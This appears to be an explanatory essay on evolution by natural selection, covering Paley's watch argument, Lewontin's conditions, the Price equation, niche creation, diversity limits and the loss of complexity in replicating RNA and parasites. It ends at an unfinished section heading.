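# Evolution without a designer: new niches, growing complexity and what they imply for artificial systems

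## How can a process without a plan build anything?

Evolution is change in the heritable characteristics of a population over generations. Life on Earth goes back nearly four billion years, and the descendants of its earliest known forms now include soil bacteria, oaks, tapeworms and people. Biologists explain much of this change by natural selection, in which a population changes because some heritable variants leave more descendants than others. They also use natural selection to explain adaptations, which are features such as wings and eyes that suit an organism to its way of life. Populations also change through genetic drift, in which some individuals leave more offspring by luck alone. Neither process includes a plan of what to make, even though an eye looks very much as if somebody planned it.

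### Paley's watch and Darwin's reply

William Paley, an English clergyman, gave the argument from function to a designer its best-known form in *Natural Theology* (1802). He wrote that someone who finds a stone on a heath may suppose it has always been there. A watch needs a different explanation, because its spring, chain and wheels work together to show the hour, and could not do so if their shapes or positions were different. Paley concluded that the watch must have had a maker. He found parts similarly suited to a use throughout nature, and compared the eye with a telescope. A fish's lens, for example, is rounder than a land animal's, as it must be to focus light entering the eye from water.

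Paley also anticipated the objection that animals have parents and watches do not. He imagined a watch that contains the machinery to make another watch like itself, and argued that this would only increase our admiration for the maker. In his view, the earlier watch explains why the later one exists, but not why its parts fit their purpose. Tracing the line back through a thousand watches brings us no closer to explaining that fit, just as adding links to a chain cannot make it hang from nothing. He allowed that a long series could remove the difficulty if the difficulty shrank with each step back. He saw no sign of that in a line of watches, and he was right if each watch is an exact copy of the one before.

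In Charles Darwin's theory, published in 1859, a complex organ becomes easier to explain as its history is traced back through a line of ancestors. Offspring are not exact copies of their parents, and some of the differences affect how many offspring they leave. A distant ancestor can therefore have had a much simpler and less effective version of the organ, with each later stage adding only a small improvement. In *The Autobiography of Charles Darwin*, written mainly in 1876, Darwin (1958) recalled that he had once found Paley's argument conclusive. He now thought that it failed, because the hinge of a bivalve shell no longer had to be the work of an intelligent being, as the hinge of a door is. He saw no more design in variation and selection than in the direction of the wind. The theory defeats Paley's inference from complex organs to a designer, but it leaves open whether a designer is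 responsible for the laws of nature. Darwin still believed in a First Cause when he published the theory, and only gradually became an agnostic.

### The three conditions

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three conditions:

- **Variation.** Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- **Differences in reproduction.** The variants survive and reproduce at different rates in a given environment.
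- **Heredity.** Parents and offspring resemble each other in fitness, which is the expected number of descendants that a variant leaves in that environment.

As long as all three conditions hold, the population will change. None of them requires a goal or anything in the process that represents the result in advance.

Lewontin pointed out that the list specifies no mechanism of inheritance, so inheritance can be cultural as well as genetic. He also noted that it does not require scarcity, although Darwin came to his idea by reading Malthus on overpopulation. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and one divides faster, the faster strain's share of the population rises without any struggle over food.

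The conditions don't require organisms either. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, with an enzyme that copies it, then added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme sometimes made mistakes, and it copied some of the resulting mutants faster than the original. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled in number every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. If the two started in equal numbers and supplies lasted, there would be about 1,450 mutants for every original after 41 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every 1.0 minute, so the mutant had no advantage. A variant can therefore be called fitter only in relation to a particular environment.

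The heredity condition requires parents and offspring to correlate in fitness, and inheriting genes does not guarantee this. Suppose that individuals with two different versions of a gene do better than individuals with two copies of either version. The population can settle at a fixed mixture of the two versions, even though offspring inherit them and individuals differ in fitness. At that point, Lewontin notes, parents and offspring no longer correlate in fitness, and selection continues without changing the mixture. Such complications are one reason philosophers still work on how to word the conditions. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls Lewontin's version perhaps the most commonly cited summary, and proposes two new formulations because he thinks such summaries can serve two different roles.

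### How much does selection change?

Lewontin's conditions tell us when a population will change, but not by how much. George Price (1970), a former chemist and science journalist, published an equation that divides the change in any measurable character into two parts. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, slightly simplified, it is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the character, say body length, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from the parents' generation to the offspring's. Relative fitness, w, is a parent's contribution to the next generation divided by the average contribution. Δz is the difference in z between a parent and its offspring, and E is the average over all parents. The covariance, Cov, is positive if longer parents tend to leave more offspring, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if length and number of offspring have no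 linear association.

In words, the observed change in a trait's average equals a selection term plus a transmission term. If long animals leave more offspring, the selection term raises the average length, but if offspring also tend to be shorter than their parents, the transmission term lowers it.

The Price equation follows by algebra from the definitions of its symbols, so it cannot be false, but it also cannot predict anything. Critics have compared it to a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. He defends the equation as a general definition of selection that also applies outside biology. Price's own example was a university course. If the chance of passing varies with IQ, and IQs stay the same during the course, the selection term gives the difference in average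 IQ between the students who enter and those who finish. Gardner's defence seems right, but a prediction also requires facts about who reproduces and how offspring differ from their parents.

Ronald Fisher, a statistician and geneticist, had published an important special case in 1930 and named it the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Let the character z be fitness itself, and suppose that there is no mutation, so that offspring have exactly the fitness of their parents. The transmission term is then zero. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, who reviews the biological theory before adapting it to AI systems that design their successors, gives the result in this form:

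change in mean fitness = variance in fitness ÷ mean fitness

A variance is never negative, so under these assumptions mean fitness can rise or stay level but cannot fall.

If three equally common variants leave 1, 2 and 3 offspring per individual, mean fitness is 2. The variance is the average squared distance from that mean, (1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3, or 2/3. Dividing the variance by the mean gives a gain in mean fitness of 1/3, so the next generation's mean should be about 2.33. Counting offspring gives the same result. The variants now make up 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 of the population, so mean fitness is 14/6. The table continues the calculation.

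| Generation | Shares of variants 1, 2 and 3 | Mean fitness | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 17%, 33%, 50% | 2.33 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 7%, 29%, 64% | 2.57 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 3%, 22%, 75% | 2.72 | 0.26 |

The gains get smaller because selection uses up the variation it depends on. Mean fitness approaches 3 but cannot exceed it, because no variant in the population has a higher fitness. Selection only sorts existing variants, so a population can build something new only if new variants arise. In living things, these come ultimately from mutations, which are errors in copying.

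Mutation brings back the transmission term, which is usually negative because most mutations that affect fitness reduce it. Suppose that in the first generation of the example, one offspring in three, whatever its parent, has a harmful mutation that lowers its fitness by 1. Mutation then lowers average fitness by 1/3, which cancels the 1/3 that selection added, so the mean stays at 2.

With enough mutation, the variant with the highest fitness need not win. Biologists often picture fitness as the height of a landscape in which neighbouring points are similar genotypes (a genotype is an organism's genetic make-up). Offspring born on a narrow peak soon mutate off it, while those born on a broad hill mostly land on ground nearly as high. Harris's formula for long-run growth shows how much this matters in a landscape with two dimensions. A population on a peak about as wide as a typical mutational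 step grows at only 38% of the rate that the summit would allow, compared with about 90% on a peak ten times as wide. If the wider peak is half as high, its population still wins, because it grows at about 45% of the rate that the narrow peak's summit would allow. This is called survival of the flattest, and Harris cites experiments with viruses that support it.

*Fundamental Theorems of Evolution* (Queller, 2017) derives Fisher's theorem from Price's equation and shows other limits to it. In sexual species, reproduction breaks up combinations of genes, so only the additive part of the variance counts, which is roughly the part that offspring can reliably inherit. The derivation also sets aside the transmission term, which contains changes in the environment as well as mutation. A population can improve in every generation by the standards of the previous one and still have no more offspring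 than it used to, because its competitors have improved or the climate has changed. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that organisms get better in any lasting sense, although Fisher compared it to the second law of thermodynamics.

### Building without foresight

Price's selection term depends on the current fitness of parents, not on what a variant might make possible a thousand generations later. For a complex organ to evolve by selection, each step towards it must therefore increase fitness as soon as it appears. The exceptions are steps whose effect on fitness is zero, or small enough for drift to carry them through a population.

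Natural selection could form an eye gradually if each partial eye were useful, though Darwin admitted that the idea seems absurd at first. A patch of light-sensitive cells is enough to tell day from night or detect a passing shadow. If the patch sinks into a cup, the animal can also tell where the light comes from. Narrowing the mouth of the cup produces a dim image, and a lens makes the image bright and sharp. Living animals have eyes of all these kinds; the nautilus, a relative of the squid, sees through a pinhole without a lens. Because these animals are cousins of the species with better eyes, not their ancestors, they show that a path exists but not that evolution took it. Darwin accepted that his theory would collapse if anyone found a complex organ that small successive changes could not have produced. He knew of none, though he conceded that the electric organs of fishes were a serious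 difficulty.

Many organs also began by doing a different job. Darwin saw two ways this can happen. One organ may perform several functions at once, as the gut of a dragonfly larva both digests food and takes in oxygen, and selection can then specialise it for one of them. Or two organs may share a function, as in fish that breathe with gills and also gulp air, and one of the two is then free to change. Biologists now think that the swim bladder, the gas-filled sac that keeps many fish afloat, evolved from simple lungs, whereas Darwin believed that the lungs of land vertebrates evolved from the swim bladder. In either order, an organ for one purpose became an organ for another, and no early stage had to be a preparation for the later use.

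The same lack of foresight explains why bad designs last. In mammals, the left nerve to the larynx, or voice box, leaves the brain as part of a larger nerve, runs down into the chest, loops under the main artery from the heart and climbs back up the neck. In a giraffe the detour is several metres long. The layout makes sense as an inheritance from fish, in which the corresponding nerve takes a short path behind one of the gill arteries. As necks grew longer and the heart moved further from the head, the nerve stayed looped under the artery and lengthened in small steps, each of which did little harm. An engineer would cut the nerve and run it directly, but selection can reroute it only if the embryos at every intermediate stage develop and survive, and no mammal species is known to have a direct route.

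Selection can even spread a variant that harms its carriers. Lewontin describes gene variants in house mice that spread because a male with one copy passes it to far more than half of his sperm. Mice with two copies die or are sterile, depending on the variant. If every mouse in a small population has two copies of a variant that causes sterility, the population will die out. Nothing in the process compares the variant's advantage in the sperm with the later harm to the population.

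We can still reasonably say that the heart is *for* pumping blood. TalkOrigins Archive's *Evolution and Philosophy* treats such statements as shorthand for history, in this case that hearts exist today because ancestors whose hearts pumped better left more descendants. It compares a stockbroker, who aims to make a profit, with a stock market, which has outcomes but no goals. The comparison is good, except that a market consists of people who plan, whereas the copying of genes involves no planning at any level.

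### Niches and complexity

What selection can build depends on the niches available. A niche is the way a kind of organism makes its living, including the resources, conditions and other organisms it depends on. One place can contain several niches. A single tree can provide one for a leaf-eating caterpillar, another for the wasp that lays its eggs in the caterpillar, and a third for the fungus that rots the heartwood. A lineage can also change niche before its body has changed much. Darwin pointed to a South American woodpecker that feeds on open plains, and to upland geese that keep their webbed feet but rarely go near water. The new niche changes which variants leave the most descendants, so selection begins to alter the body as well.

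Complexity is harder to define, and biologists use the word in at least three senses. The simplest is the number of different kinds of parts in a system, such as cell types in an animal. Below, complexity has this meaning unless another measure is mentioned. A second sense is the number of levels of nesting. A bacterium is a single cell, an animal is a body made of cells, and an ant colony is a society made of bodies.

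The third sense, functional information, measures how rare it is for an arrangement of parts to do a particular job. Consider all the possible arrangements, and find the fraction F that do the job at least as well as the one in question. The functional information, in bits, is then:

I = −log₂ F

If one RNA sequence in 1,024 can bind a certain molecule as well as a given sequence does, that sequence has 10 bits of functional information for the task. If only one in about a million can, it has 20 bits.

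These measures can disagree because they count different things. When identical cells stay together as a colony, nesting rises by a level, though the colony has only one kind of cell. Nesting can also rise while each unit loses internal parts. A human red blood cell has no nucleus. *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism that has to do everything for itself, has two kinds of nucleus, a feeding groove and pumps that expel water. A heap of scrap metal contains many kinds of parts, but almost any rearrangement would make an equally good heap, so its functional information as a heap is close to zero. A mutation that improves an enzyme can raise its functional information without adding any parts.

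The measures also differ in how easily researchers can apply them. Palaeontologists can count some kinds of parts in fossils and can often recognise levels of nesting. Functional information requires an estimate of how many alternatives would have worked, which researchers can make for short molecules but not for a whole animal. The answer also changes with the function they choose. Anyone who claims that life tends towards complexity therefore has to name the measure first, whether they mean a passive spread away from a simple beginning or a driven bias towards increase.

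## Where do new niches come from, and do they run out?

Selection can adapt a lineage to a new way of living only where one is possible. Some niches exist before anything uses them, such as those on a newly cooled volcanic island. Organisms create others when they alter their surroundings, serve as food or shelter for other organisms, or evolve in response to enemies and competitors.

### Empty islands and emptied seas

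A lineage has an ecological opportunity when it has access to resources that few competitors are using. The first colonists of a remote island can have this opportunity, as can the survivors of a mass extinction that removed the previous users. If the lineage then splits into several forms that live in different ways, biologists call this an adaptive radiation.

The Galápagos finches are the best-known case of one species splitting into many that live in different ways. Their ancestors arrived from the American mainland within the last few million years, and about 17 species now live on the islands. Some crush hard seeds with deep beaks, others probe cactus flowers or pick insects off leaves, and the woodpecker finch uses twigs to pull grubs out of holes. Competition can drive such a split. When most birds eat the same seeds, those seeds run short, and a bird whose beak suits another food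 has more to eat. It tends to leave more offspring until its type becomes common too. On the mainland, it would have to compete with woodpeckers and warblers, which already eat much of that other food.

Opportunity does not guarantee a radiation, though. Mockingbirds also colonised the Galápagos, but they formed only four species, which live in similar ways on different islands.

Empty niches also do not always fill at once. The extinction at the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago, killed most species in the sea. *Taxonomic and ecologic transitions in Triassic marine bivalve communities* traces what followed among clams and their relatives. Their range of lifestyles increased markedly in two later stages of the Triassic, the first of which began some five million years after the extinction. Each stage added two new lifestyles. In South China the number of species fluctuated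 while the range of lifestyles stayed stable, so counting species is not a reliable way to count niches.

### Niches that organisms make

John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman gave the fullest account of niche construction in a 2003 book of that name. Organisms change their own or others' environment, and so change how selection acts on the organisms living there. Offspring inherit the altered environment as well as genes. A young beaver, for instance, grows up beside a pond its parents made.

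The largest known example of organisms creating new niches is the oxygen in the air, which began to build up about 2.4 billion years ago. Cyanobacteria use sunlight to split water and release oxygen as waste. This oxygen was poisonous to many organisms of the time. But a cell gets roughly fifteen times as much usable energy from sugar by burning it with oxygen as by only fermenting it. This made room for organisms with much higher energy needs, including, far later, animals that hunt. Some of the oxygen also turned into ozone, which shields the land from ultraviolet light.

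Cyanobacteria made the air breathable as a by-product. Selection did not favour them for it, because their competitors shared the same air. Richard Dawkins has objected to using the term "niche construction" for both this and the beaver's dam. A dam benefits the beavers that build it, so selection can improve dams. His distinction matters less for explaining where niches come from than for explaining adaptations, since a by-product can open niches as well as an adaptation can.

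Organisms are also niches for other organisms. When a gall wasp lays an egg in an oak, the tree grows a swelling, or gall, around the larva. Other wasps lay their eggs in the gall, and still others attack the larvae inside. Each new species in such a system is a possible host for another.

Microbes provide similar openings by leaking substances that other microbes can eat, which biologists call cross-feeding. In *Microbial diversification is maintained in an experimentally evolved synthetic community*, Al-Tameemi and Rodríguez-Verdugo (2024) studied two bacterial species, one of which feeds the other this way. The species that received the food split into two types, and both persisted only while the feeding partner was present, which suggests that this kind of niche disappears when the organism supplying it does.

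### Enemies and competitors

In coevolution, two or more lineages each change the selection that acts on the other. The American biologist Leigh Van Valen built a theory around this in 1973, after studying how long groups of organisms last in the fossil record. He found that within a given kind of organism, a group's probability of extinction stays roughly constant however long it has existed. If 5% of the surviving genera die out every million years, about 60% will last 10 million years and 36% will last 20 million. A genus that has lasted 20 million years is no safer than a new one, which is odd if lineages become better adapted as they age.

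Van Valen explained the constant rate of extinction by proposing that a species' environment consists largely of other species, which are also adapting. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The constant rate is weak evidence for this explanation, because accidents that strike old and new genera alike would also produce it.

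In 1979, Dawkins and John Krebs described one form of coevolution as an arms race, in which an improvement on one side favours an improvement on the other. They pointed out that losing can harm one side more than the other. A fox that loses a chase misses a meal, but a rabbit that loses one has no more offspring, so selection for speed may be stronger on rabbits. Speed also has drawbacks, and the arms race can stop when the drawbacks of running any faster would outweigh the benefits.

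The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij's theory of escalation puts more weight on enemies in general. During the Mesozoic era, crabs and fishes that could crush shells became more common. Many snails evolved thicker shells with narrower openings, and more bivalves lived buried in the seabed. Stronger claws also help crabs against rival crabs, so the crabs may not have been responding to the snails. Predators helped move burrowing clams into a different niche from that of their ancestors on the surface.

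Coevolution creates new niches, but it may often settle down. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, modelled three interacting species as players in an evolutionary game. All three kept adapting in only a very small minority of the possible outcomes.

### The same bacterium in still and shaken tubes

In *Adaptive radiation in a heterogeneous environment*, Rainey and Travisano (1998) compared how populations evolve with more and fewer niches, which fossils and islands cannot show. They used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a common bacterium that needs oxygen, and started each population from a single cell, so all later variation had to come from new mutations. The populations grew in small containers, each holding 6 millilitres of the same nutrient broth at the same temperature. Some containers stood still, so conditions at the surface and deeper in the broth could differ.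 The others were shaken to keep the broth mixed.

Every day the researchers opened three containers of each kind, spread samples on plates and classified at least 100 colonies per container by appearance. The ancestor forms smooth colonies. Within three days, the still populations also contained two main new types, the wrinkly spreader and the fuzzy spreader, and these populations remained diverse for the ten days of the experiment. The shaken populations contained only the smooth type.

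The variety in still broth might have been temporary, with one mutant on its way to replacing the rest. To test this, Rainey and Travisano let ten populations diversify for a week, then used each to start two more, one still and one shaken. Over the next two weeks, diversity stayed high in still broth and fell rapidly in shaken broth. Diversity recovered when they returned shaken populations to still conditions.

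They also tested why the types coexist. If each type is best at using a different part of the environment, it should do well when rare, because few others compete for that part. They mixed the types in pairs at a ratio of about 100 to 1 and compared growth rates over a week. In five of the six combinations the rare type increased relative to the common one, with median growth rates between 1.46 and 2.20 times as high. In the sixth, the fuzzy spreader could not invade a population of wrinkly spreaders. It seems to persist in the full community because the smooth type is also present.

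The wrinkly spreader has an advantage because its cells stick together and form a mat at the surface, where they can reach both oxygen from the air and food from the broth. As the type becomes common, the mat grows heavier until it sinks and the advantage disappears. According to the review *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations*, the fuzzy spreader forms rafts at the surface, which repeatedly collapse and form again. Researchers at first thought that it lived at the bottom, but later work revealed the rafts.

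The experiment is strong evidence that the same ancestor diversifies when its environment contains different places to live, but not when it is uniform. The bacteria help create those places. Early colonists use up oxygen in the broth, and *New Insights into the Effects of Several Environmental Parameters* describes the resulting oxygen gradient as ecosystem engineering by the bacteria. The surface is a valuable niche partly because the bacteria have depleted the oxygen elsewhere in the container. Shaking the container removes the gradient as fast as the bacteria create it.

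The number of places is only one of the factors that affect the outcome. Rainey and Travisano saw much less predictable results in containers a hundredth of the size, which held fewer cells and therefore fewer mutants. Kassen, Llewellyn and Rainey (2004), in *Ecological constraints on diversification in a model adaptive radiation*, found that energy supply and disturbance affect how far the bacterium diversifies. Still conditions produced lasting diversity much less often in yeast. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* describes a study of 1,000 yeast populations in which only 10% evolved a stable pair of types, one attached to the wall of the container and one at the bottom.

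### Does diversity beget diversity?

The types already living in a place might leave newcomers more room or less. *Community diversity is associated with intra-species genetic diversity and gene loss* describes both possibilities. Under what ecologists call "diversity begets diversity", residents create niches by changing the environment, and competition favours lineages that move into new niches. Under what they call "ecological controls", the number of niches is limited, so a diverse community leaves little room for further diversification.

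Charles Elton, a founder of animal ecology, thought in 1946 that he had found evidence of such controls. *Does diversity beget diversity in microbiomes?* recounts that he compared 49 samples of animal communities. Each sample had about one species per genus, whereas the pooled samples had about four. Elton concluded that competition keeps close relatives, which tend to have similar niches, from living together. However, his ratio is not enough to demonstrate competition, because any small sample from a long list of species will tend to contain few from the same genus, even if the species don't interact.

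Experiments can separate these explanations. Researchers have introduced various combinations of *Pseudomonas* specialists into still broth before adding the smooth ancestor, and according to the review of biofilm experiments, the results further support the need for unoccupied niches. *Co‐Existence Slows Diversification in Experimental Populations of E. coli and P. fluorescens* (Howells, Sezmis and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect from a different species. The researchers grew *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium, and *P. fluorescens* separately and together in still tubes for eight weeks. When grown alone, *E. coli* evolved a second type with small colonies in all five tubes, and this type made up 27% of the population on average. The second type did not evolve in any of the tubes *E. coli* shared with *P. fluorescens*. *P. fluorescens* diversified whether or not *E. coli* was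 present.

*E. coli* had over a third as many cells in the shared tubes as when grown alone, so a lack of mutants is unlikely to explain the difference. Perhaps *P. fluorescens* used the leftovers that the small-colony type would have lived on, but the experiment did not test this. The researchers also could not find the mutation behind the small colonies.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Howells and colleagues cite one in which natural microbial communities restricted the diversification of *P. fluorescens*, and two in which competitors increased it. In one of these two, the competitors were closely related strains, and in the other, diversity rose with the number of competing species. The pair studied by Al-Tameemi and Rodríguez-Verdugo also supports the idea, because neither of the two new types lasted without the feeding partner. In the human gut, species tend to be more genetically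 diverse where the whole community is more diverse. This correlation fits the idea too, but something else, such as a varied diet, could raise both.

Existing diversity promotes further diversity in some communities but not in others. Much seems to depend on whether the residents supply unused resources or use up the ones a new type would need. A resident can do both, which may be why the number of species already present is a poor guide to whether diversity will increase.

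### Is there a limit to the number of species?

The same disagreement exists at the scale of continents and millions of years. Leaving migration aside, the number of species changes as follows:

change in species per million years = (speciation rate − extinction rate) × number of species

Speciation and extinction rates are both per species. Suppose the speciation rate is 0.3 when there are hardly any species and falls by 0.002 with each species added. If the extinction rate is always 0.1, the two rates are equal at 100 species, and diversity rises below that number and falls above it. If the extinction rate drops to 0.06, the balance moves to 120 species. But if the speciation rate stops falling at 0.15 while extinction stays at 0.1, the growth rate per species is lower than it was at first, yet diversity never stops growing. A slowdown alone therefore does not prove that there is a limit.

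Daniel Rabosky and Allen Hurlbert argued in 2015 that such limits largely control how many species a continent holds. A region's energy supply supports a limited number of individuals. Dividing them among more species makes each population smaller, and small populations die out more easily. Supporters of limits cite the larger numbers of species in regions with more plant growth, and evolutionary trees in which new branches appear more slowly towards the present. *The carrying capacity for species richness* (Storch and Okie, 2019) treats these limits as equilibria that diversity tends to move towards, though an equilibrium can shift if conditions change.

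Harmon and Harrison (2015) took the opposite side in *Species Diversity Is Dynamic and Unbounded at Local and Continental Scales*, arguing that the slowdown in evolutionary trees may be an artefact. Trees often leave out species, especially young ones that biologists have not yet recognised as separate, so recent branching looks rarer than it was. Many trees also combine species from different parts of the world, which cannot be competing for the same niches. On energy, they cite work on deep-sea floor foraminifera, single-celled organisms whose diversity rises with temperature but not with the food supply.

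Harmon and Harrison's most direct evidence is biological invasion. Over two centuries, California gained more than 1,000 plant species from elsewhere and lost only 28 of its own. In a review of 62 experiments, adding seeds of other species to plant communities increased the number of species there, even in undisturbed plots. Full communities should not gain species this way, so Harmon and Harrison are right that these communities had room. But two centuries may be too short for slow extinctions to show, and moving a plant to California does not increase the number of plant species on Earth. Invasions are therefore better evidence about local limits than about global ones.

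They also complain that their opponents can explain away any contrary evidence by claiming that the limit has moved. This is a fair criticism unless researchers can measure what sets the limit. Cerezer, Machac and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent attempt to do so in *Diversity patterns in terrestrial tetrapod clades are governed by equilibrium dynamics*. They mapped where the species in each of 129 groups of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals live. For each group, they compared four explanations of why some places have more species than others.

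An equilibrium set by plant productivity, with little influence from speciation rates or elapsed time, fitted best in 92 of the 129 groups (71%). An explanation based on how long lineages had been accumulating in a place fitted best in about 11%, and the two based on speciation rates in about 9% each. Time mattered more in younger groups, as expected if they had not yet reached equilibrium.

This is good evidence that productivity matters, but it supports an equilibrium less directly. Cerezer and colleagues suggest that productivity works mainly by lowering extinction, but they used only living species, which do not give reliable estimates of extinction rates. They also do not regard productivity as a hard limit.

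Fossils give more direct evidence about extinction. According to *Phylogenetic estimation of diversity-dependent biogeographic rates using deep learning*, the marine invertebrate record shows that when there are more kinds of animals, extinction tends to be faster and new kinds tend to appear more slowly. *Global Diversification Rates of Ferns Across Spatial and Climatic Gradients* cites a similar slowdown in ferns when there are many genera. Harmon and Harrison accept that diversity can slow its own growth to some extent, but hold that it is limited only if the effect is strong enough to stop that growth. They said they would change their minds if fossils and evolutionary trees showed an effect that strong, if both speciation and changes in form slowed as niches filled, and if most natural communities either resisted invaders or lost one species for each one gained.

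The evidence so far does not meet all three conditions. *Speciation History Shapes Patterns of Assemblage Species Richness in Birds*, a June 2026 study, still treats the question as open. It gives two possible reasons why older species are more likely to be present in a community. If there is no limit, colonisation may be slow, but if there is a limit, the older species may have arrived first and taken the available niches.

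The most plausible view is that competition slows diversification in many groups, but that any limits on diversity can change. Oxygen is the clearest example, since it changed how much energy organisms could get from their food. Vermeij and Roopnarine add that cooperation between species can make an ecosystem more productive, which gives all of them more resources. A continent with little room for new species now might hold many more after some of its inhabitants have changed it.

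### More niches without more parts

Niches can thus multiply without any organism seeking them, but their new occupants need not be more complex than their ancestors. Damage to an existing system can be enough to allow a new way of living. In still broth, one type of bacterium became three, but the wrinkly spreader is no more elaborate than its ancestor. According to Howells and colleagues, most wrinkly spreaders arise through mutations that disrupt the regulation of existing genes and so make the cells produce too much of a sticky form of cellulose. The yeast that attached to the walls of their containers could do so because mutations had disrupted their production of ergosterol, a component of their membranes.

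Living with other species can make an organism either less or more likely to lose working genes. When Al-Tameemi and Rodríguez-Verdugo grew the dependent species alone, mutations that disabled genes for its flagella, the whip-like structures that bacteria swim with, spread through the whole population. These mutations did not take over when the feeding partner was present. In the human gut, however, gene loss within species is more common in more diverse communities, possibly because a bacterium no longer needs the genes for making a nutrient that its neighbours leak.

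## When does selection add complexity, and when does it remove it?

The bacteria and yeasts that moved into new niches by losing working genes remained complete cells. A replicator can lose far more if its surroundings supply everything it needs.

### RNA that only had to be copied

In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (1967), Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman tested what would happen to RNA if selection rewarded only copying speed. They used the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. In nature, this RNA carries instructions for the virus's coat and for part of the enzyme that copies it. In the test tube, the researchers supplied the enzyme and the building blocks, so the RNA needed only the sequences that allow the enzyme to recognise and copy it.

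The enzyme copied the RNA for 20 minutes. The researchers then moved 8% of the mixture to a tube of fresh supplies, and they made 74 transfers in all. From the fourteenth transfer, they cut the copying time in stages to 5 minutes, which favoured the molecules that the enzyme finished first. After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer produce infectious virus. By the ninth, the full-length molecule had disappeared, and by the seventy-fourth, the RNA had lost 83% of its length.

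The enzyme now added building blocks to RNA 2.6 times as fast. Each molecule was only 17% as long as the original, so the enzyme produced new molecules about 15 times as fast. Shortening alone would account for only about a sixfold increase, so the surviving sequence probably also works better with the enzyme. It was not a random fragment of the viral RNA, because the enzyme cannot fully copy those. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, it had lost all the original genes but kept the recognition sequence.

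The result was different when RNA had to provide its own copying enzyme. Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, put such an RNA into water droplets in oil, along with the machinery that translates RNA into protein. They ran 240 rounds of five hours each, adding fresh droplets and mixing the contents after every round. Short RNAs without the enzyme gene still appeared as parasites, copied by the enzyme that other RNAs encoded. They could not replace those RNAs everywhere, because a droplet that contains only parasites cannot make new enzyme.

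Over about the last 50 rounds, three lineages that encoded the enzyme coexisted with two that did not. The enzyme from one lineage could copy all five. Two further runs, which branched off at round 76, also produced several coexisting lineages. But when the researchers restarted the experiment with one RNA from each of the five lineages, one lineage soon died out and the other four persisted for at least 22 rounds. The population had gained new kinds of replicator, each partly dependent on the others, although none of the RNAs had gained a new gene.

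### Animals without guts or nerves

Like Spiegelman's test tube, a parasite's host supplies much of what a free-living animal has to get for itself. Myxozoans are microscopic parasites that usually alternate between a fish and a worm. Biologists once classed them with single-celled organisms, but their DNA shows they are cnidarians, the group that includes jellyfish and corals. *Agent of Whirling Disease Meets Orphan Worm* lists what they have lost since their ancestors lived freely, including tissue layers, the gut, and nerve and sensory cells. One species, *Kudoa iwatai*, has lost more than two-thirds of the genes its ancestors are thought to have had, as Weber, Paulini and Blaxter (2025) report in *Myxozoan parasite genomes assembled from contaminated host data*.

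The loss goes furthest in *Henneguya salminicola*, which lives in the muscle of salmon. In *A cnidarian parasite of salmon*, Yahalomi, Atkinson and colleagues (2020) found no trace of DNA in the parasite's mitochondria, the compartments where animal cells use oxygen to release energy from food. They found mitochondrial DNA in a close relative, *Myxobolus squamalis*, using the same methods, so a fault in the methods is unlikely. The relative also has 58 genes in its cell nucleus for copying and reading mitochondrial DNA, whereas *H. salminicola* has six. One of the *H. salminicola* genes for copying that DNA is broken, with three mutations that each cut the protein short.

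*H. salminicola* has therefore almost certainly lost the ability to breathe oxygen. Salmon white muscle can work without oxygen, and the worms that are probably the parasite's other host can live without it, so the ability may have been of little use. The parasite still has the compartments, and about as many genes for their other chemical work as the relative has.

Selection may have removed the useless genes because copying and maintaining them takes energy, and Yahalomi and colleagues note that this matters more in a small genome. They accept that drift could also explain the loss, because nothing stops a useless gene from decaying. Weber and colleagues give a reason to doubt that saving energy is the whole explanation. Repeated sequences make up about 40% or more of the DNA in the two *Kudoa* genomes they assembled, and a lineage under strong selection to save on DNA should have lost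 much of that too.

The animals simplified in stages. *Apoptotic gene loss in Cnidaria is associated with transition to parasitism* compares genes for programmed cell death across Cnidaria and finds fewer of them in a less simplified parasite than in free-living cnidarians, and fewer still in the most simplified myxozoans. Parasites can also keep or multiply the genes they use to live in a host, as Guo, Atkinson and colleagues (2022) point out in *A myxozoan genome reveals mosaic evolution in a parasitic cnidarian*.

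### What an extra part has to repay

Selection favours an extra part only in environments where the part helps more than it harms. Suppose a gene slows a bacterium's growth by 1%, but speeds it up by 4% whenever a certain sugar is present. The gene is a net benefit if the sugar is present more than a quarter of the time. Where the sugar appears only one day in ten, bacteria without the gene will replace those with it. A varied environment can therefore favour more parts than a uniform one, but only in organisms that encounter the variety.

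Darwin recognised that selection can either add complexity or remove it. *Evolution and complexity* (Miconi, 2008) notes that later writers have quoted Darwin's remark that natural selection leads towards more specialised organs, but left out the passage that follows. In that passage, Darwin writes that selection can fit a being to a life in which some organs are useless, causing "retrogression in the scale of organisation". He also asks what good it would do an intestinal worm to be highly organised. Miconi concludes that lineages may gain from simplicity as readily as from complexity. Whether gains and losses of complexity have balanced over the history of life is a separate question that requires fossil evidence.

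### Spare copies and new jobs

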